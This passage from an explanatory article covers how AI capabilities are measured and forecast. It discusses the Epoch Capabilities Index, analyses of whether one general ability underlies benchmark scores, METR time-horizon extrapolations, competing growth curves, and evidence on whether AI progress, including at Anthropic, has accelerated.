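Epoch has also tightened the rule for inclusion. At least four of an AI's scores now have to lie between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Anyone comparing two ECI values should check that both come from the same version:

| Version | Method | Uncertainty |
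|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Least squares, with WinoGrande at 0 | Change in ability that raises the error by 5% |
| ECI before November 2026 | Least squares, scaled to 130 and 150 | 90% bootstrap interval |
| ECI since November 2026 | Bayesian, scaled to 130 and 150 | 90% credible interval |

Anthropic also calculates its own ECI, mostly from internal benchmarks. The summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that few results link Anthropic's version to Epoch's public data, so its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

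### Is one number enough?

The index assumes that a single dimension of ability underlies scores on all its benchmarks, and those scores are strongly correlated. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between each pair of benchmarks, using the AIs that had taken both. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Ho and colleagues found that their single scale explained an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

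Principal component analysis tests the assumption more directly. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between AIs, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Greg Burnham, applied it in 2025 to the data behind the index. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it works as a measure of general capability.

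The second component was barely larger than expected from random data. It gives positive weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The highest-scoring AIs were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 scored lowest. The remaining components looked like noise.

These results depend on which AIs and benchmarks go into the table. Burnham used only benchmarks from 2023 or later and AIs with at least eight scores, and he filled each gap using the five most similar AIs. Filling gaps this way could make the table look more orderly than it is. Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. According to *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while a study by Ilić from the same year found only one. The blog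 attributes such conflicts to samples of AIs and tests that are too narrow to settle the matter.

#### A strong first component without a common cause

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. AIs' abilities can correlate simply because developers improve many things at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks with results spanning a long period will correlate more strongly, because AIs released years apart differ on almost any task.

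A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose coding and mathematics skills are unrelated among AIs released in the same year, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, and developers improve both skills by 10 points a year. If we pool the AIs from three successive years, the correlation between the two skills is 0.88, and the first principal component captures 94% of the variance. Yet among AIs from the same year, coding skill doesn't help us predict mathematics skill.

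Burnham offers two possible explanations for the real pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one separately because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its AIs exceptional at advanced mathematics.

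He suggests testing AIs on something unusual that they cannot have seen in training. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes a test of roughly this kind. AIs continue newly generated sequences, and the difficulty of each sequence is calculated from the complexity of the rule behind it, without using the tested AIs' results. Across twelve AIs, ability on this test correlated at 0.76 with the ECI, which supports the index as a measure of something broader than its own benchmarks. But with only twelve AIs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The contingent explanation also remains possible, because newer AIs may be better at sequences too.

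#### More than one ability

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each test-taker four abilities, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It also includes estimated human scores. This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did.

Much of that advantage may come from including people. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI but close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many AIs show the opposite pattern. No single order of difficulty fits both groups. The better predictions are strong evidence against putting humans and AIs on one scale, but weaker evidence that AIs alone need four scales.

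The data are also too sparse to identify the four abilities reliably. Only 6% of the table had entries, and repeated fits disagreed until the analysts added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs gave somewhat different answers. The fourth ability may partly reflect gaps in the table, because nobody has run its main benchmarks on recent leading AIs.

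A single number works well for comparing AIs released years apart, whichever explanation is right, because the later AI is usually better at nearly everything. It is less reliable for choosing between two AIs of the same generation, where their particular strengths can matter more than a difference of a few points.

### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI also publishes indices for particular fields, which show some of the differences in ability that the overall number doesn't. *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method. For the mathematics index, Epoch keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit but re-estimates each AI's ability from its mathematics scores alone, using the older least-squares method. An AI with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as you would expect from an AI with a general ECI of 160,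 but less well in other fields.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found this pattern in most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general scores in mathematics, but the lead in software remained. A profile of strengths based on older AIs may therefore be out of date for newer ones.

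The separate indices cannot show whether AIs are improving faster at mathematics than at software. If mathematics scores start to rise unusually fast, the general fit, which relates scores to general ability, gives the mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes. When Epoch then uses those slopes to estimate mathematical ability, the extra speed mostly disappears. An index can still show that one AI stands out from others, but the field as a whole will appear to improve at about the overall pace.

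The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so an AI's general ECI provides little direct evidence of its hacking skill, one of the abilities safety evaluators care about most. The cybersecurity index therefore needs a different procedure, in which Epoch adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and fits everything again by least squares. Some AIs, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cybersecurity score but no general one.

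### The case for the index and the sources of bias

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presented the index as a way to track progress after single benchmarks saturate. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple calculation for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to estimate how much precision is lost as a benchmark saturates. A score of 50% would put an AI's ECI at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. Combining benchmarks lets Epoch rely on harder ones as the easier ones saturate, and it reduces the effect of an odd result on any one benchmark.

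The method still needs benchmarks that are hard enough. Hernández-Orallo notes that item response theory can't establish the difficulty of an item before anyone has solved it. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which nearly all AIs had low scores. So estimates at the very top of the scale, where interest is greatest, are often based on little reliable information.

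Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch replies that it runs its own evaluations and uses independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. This answer is fairly strong for recent AIs, since the benchmarks that rely on developers' reports are mostly old. It is weaker for AIs from 2023, many of which have few other scores.

Epoch AI is less able to correct for developers training their AIs specifically to do well on benchmarks, and it concedes that the index will overestimate such AIs. It also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight AIs, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the real gap between open and proprietary AIs may be larger than the index shows. Looking for scores that fit the statistical model badly would not solve the problem, because if training raises an AI's scores on all the benchmarks together, the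 result looks the same as higher ability.

The choice of benchmarks is another source of bias. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. Some current benchmarks are closely related, like ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, or OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0. Such pairs probably violate local independence, so the intervals may be too narrow. METR's time horizons are also among the 59 benchmarks, so agreement between the index and time horizons is not fully independent confirmation of either.

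Epoch acknowledges that specialised AIs can get a low ECI even if they excel in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, had an ECI of 95.6 on 1 September 2026. Yi-34B, a general-purpose AI of almost the same size and with the same release date, had 117.0. The 21-point gap is larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it would be a poor guide to whether DeepSeek Coder or Yi writes better code.

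## Extrapolating the trends

Neither METR nor Epoch uses release dates to estimate ability. Analysts then plot the estimates against release date and fit a line to the AIs that set a record on release. Nguyen and Fithian describe the exponential growth on METR's chart as entirely empirical, because the statistical model doesn't require it. A forecast needs a second model, of how ability changes over time, and a good fit to the test results is not evidence for this second model.

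### From a horizon to a date

In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings longer. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November, the best AI reaches a one-month horizon after about 14 months, in spring 2027. At seven months per doubling, roughly the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it takes 27 months.

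A twofold error in the starting horizon shifts the date by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead one looks. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the two paces give dates 25 months apart instead of 13. But the starting horizon can be wrong by much more than a factor of 2. The table shows how many months after February 2026 the horizon reaches a working month, using METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 and the two ends of its 95% interval:

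| Starting horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 18 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours | 14 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours | 5 months | 9 months |

All of these dates also assume that difficulty keeps rising with human time as it did on shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should. If, beyond 30 hours, each doubling of human time added only half as much difficulty, the horizon would double twice as fast even if ability kept growing at the same rate.

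Cotra gives a reason to expect something like this. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but a month-long software project usually breaks down into smaller jobs. If all long projects broke down this way, AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some AIs managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

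### Several curves through the same results

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, published in February 2026, Moss included the growth curve in a Bayesian item response model by making an AI's ability a smooth function of its release date plus a random deviation. Moss tried four functions: a straight line (which means exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. All four predicted held-out results about equally well and had almost identical average errors.

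The curves give widely different forecasts. Moss estimated when the horizon would reach 125 years, a level that AI Futures Project forecasters associate with fully automated coding. The 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 for the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 for the quadratic. The curve that levels off almost never reaches 125 years. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct, so neither includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the model treats the times humans need for the tasks as known.

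A METR researcher objected that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably count against some of the curves. Moss refitted the curves with the older AIs included, and the curves still scored about the same. But the longer record has a visible bend in 2024 that none of the four smooth curves follows well.

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks that take humans the same time vary greatly in difficulty for AIs, so "80% success" can mean either an 80% chance on a task of typical difficulty for its length or an average of 80% over all tasks of that length. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task. If a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier by 3 units of log-odds and a third are harder by 3, its chances are 80%, 99% and 17%, which average only 65%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy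 ones raise it, so the AI averages 80% only on tasks shorter than an hour.

METR's staff replied that their curve already reflects the variation in difficulty because they fit it to every attempt at every task. The variation makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon. Moss withdrew the statement that METR measures success on typical tasks, but still thought METR's number matched neither definition exactly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model that averages over tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent AIs were about twice METR's, rather than a tenth of them. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The tenfold claim therefore looks weak. Even if it were right, it would delay the forecasts by only about a year under the faster-growing curves and 1.7 years under the straight line, according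 to Moss's calculations.

ErnestScribbler tested how errors in human times affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% across many variations of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

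An error in human completion times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the times for those tasks too short. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023, so reaching 12 hours by February 2026 took 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.6 months. If the true horizon in February 2026 was 24 hours, the doubling time would be 4.1 months. Such an error would affect claims about a recent change of pace far more than the long-run trend. Over a single year with three doublings, it would cut the doubling time from 4 months to 3.

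### Straight lines depend on the scale

ECI plotted against time is close to a straight line, while METR's time horizons, plotted in hours, curve steeply upwards. Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that these are essentially the same picture on different scales. Whether progress looks linear or exponential therefore depends on the scale, and Lewis thinks there is no measure of AI on which equal steps are equal gains in capability.

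Progress in time horizons is better measured in doublings than in hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 added 7 more, a larger gain in hours than all earlier progress combined. That step was 1.3 doublings, compared with more than 6 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

The ECI isn't measured in hours, but the size of its steps depends on the logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit just as well and would space the AIs differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem and worries more about the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the AIs. New benchmarks might also cover a wider or narrower range of ability than old ones, and the statistical model can distinguish this from a real change in the AIs only under the same assumption.

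The best defence of the index is that its steps have a meaning once the curve is fixed. On WeirdML, for example, a gain of 14 points multiplies an AI's odds of success by about 3, and a gain of 6 points multiplies them by 1.6. If the best AI scores 50% this year, next year's should score about 75% at a pace of 14 points a year and 62% at a pace of 6. "Accelerating" therefore has a definite meaning that can be checked for this set of benchmarks. Lewis accepts that odds of success can form a genuine scale, but replies that being good at answering mathematics questions is not the same as being good at mathematics.

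The choice of scale is also less likely to explain a sudden change of pace than a gradual one. A smooth rescaling multiplies the pace just before and just after the change by the same factor, so a doubling is still a doubling. A scale can still produce a sudden change if it bends at that level of capability, as in METR's suite, where difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Comparing several measures helps to rule this out, but Lewis warns that benchmark designers target whatever current AIs find hard, which could distort the ECI and the time horizons in the same way.

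### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves on four measures. For each measure, it fitted the curves to earlier AIs and checked how well they predicted the AIs of the following six months. A pair of straight lines fit best on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. One line was for reasoning AIs, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other was for the rest. Reasoning AIs started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate precisely.

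The fourth measure, built from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning AIs appeared, and WeirdML tests AIs under unusual constraints, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures focus on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train AIs on the results. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that can't be checked this way.

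By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best reasoning AIs were improving by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the others. Extending the reasoning AIs' trend gave a forecast of 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. That interval spans almost 10 points, or about eight months of progress, and it assumes that the linear trend continues.

Epoch's own scores suggest that reasoning may not be the whole explanation, because progress also sped up among non-reasoning AIs. Their record score rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 130.0 in June 2024, about 3 points a year, and then to 137.6 in February 2025, about 11 points a year. The comparison rests on few AIs, and their scores have uncertainty intervals several points wide. But it fits Epoch's remark that other things changed in the same months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning.

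#### The Anthropic assessment

A second possible speed-up is more recent. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased AIs on the company's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

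Other analysis methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as sampling error. When METR included AIs from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's AIs may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's AIs are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely largely on the index.

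Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding the unreleased AIs raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks the public AIs alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos AIs, followed by the old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits METR's graph quite well.

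METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AIs helping with the research, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist instead argues that the 2024 break in the ECI was a break in OpenAI's trend, and that Anthropic's AIs showed none at the time. Anthropic's trend then roughly doubled its pace in late 2025, so each company may have had the same single speed-up from large-scale training on reasoning, with Anthropic's arriving a year later. This would also help explain why the figure for all developers is only 1.4, since OpenAI's speed-up is already in the baseline.

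The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its pace should now hold steady. If AIs are speeding up the research that produces better AIs, its pace should keep rising, and other companies should speed up too as their own AIs improve. The scores since the break cover barely a year, which is too short to tell which explanation is right.

### How earlier forecasts have done

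On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40. The best AI at the time had a horizon of about 5 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in March that her forecast already looked much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

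Kinniment and colleagues have since reported that recent AIs manage tasks of about a working week. If that means about 40 hours, it is near the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below the March guess. The comparison is rough because the task suite has changed. But the January forecast was less wrong than it looked in March, and one new record was a weak reason to more than quadruple it. Todd had noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the existing trend at 50% success, well within its confidence interval, and almost exactly on trend at 80%.

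Others have tried to predict horizons from benchmark scores, which are available sooner than METR's measurements. In February 2026 one forecaster added four benchmarks to the ECI, refitted it, and regressed the logarithm of METR's horizon on ability for eight AIs. The first fit put Opus 4.6 far above GPT-5.3 Codex, mainly because of its score on ARC-AGI-2. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with results on many benchmarks. Adding it to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. GPT-5.3 Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither had a new score.

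The conversion is even less stable at the top of the scale. The horizon doubled about every 4.7 ECI points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but about every 2.1 points between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. Claude Fable 5 scored 7.5 points above Opus 4.6, so its horizon would be about 37 hours at the older rate and nearly 150 hours at the newer one. Much of the difference between the rates comes from the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which is uncertain. If that horizon were 6 hours, the newer rate would be about 3.6 points per doubling.

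### Horizons at work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares converted horizons of this kind with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own research. At 80% success, he finds that ECI-derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best AI on the September index, he derives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies that the estimate is about 12 minutes.

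These ratios combine two uncertain numbers. The numerator depends on converting ECI to hours beyond the range where METR's old suite could measure horizons well. The denominator describes work that differs from METR's tasks, because requests inside a company may be vague or depend on other people. A company's own staff also take less time to do the same piece of work than METR's newcomers do.

Critics also told Naam that some workplace tasks may be impossible, and 80% horizons are very sensitive to that. If nobody could complete 15% of the requests, an AI would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of human time, this alone would make the 80% horizon five times shorter. They also object that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison and that Anthropic, for which Naam has little data, may be far ahead of the other two companies.

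A constant gap, even one of 33 times, would delay forecasts by only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace and 35 months at the slower one. Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more for forecasts. It is based on OpenAI's internal horizon, which rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, adding a fixed delay to METR's trend would not match progress at work. So far the claim rests on four months of data from one company.
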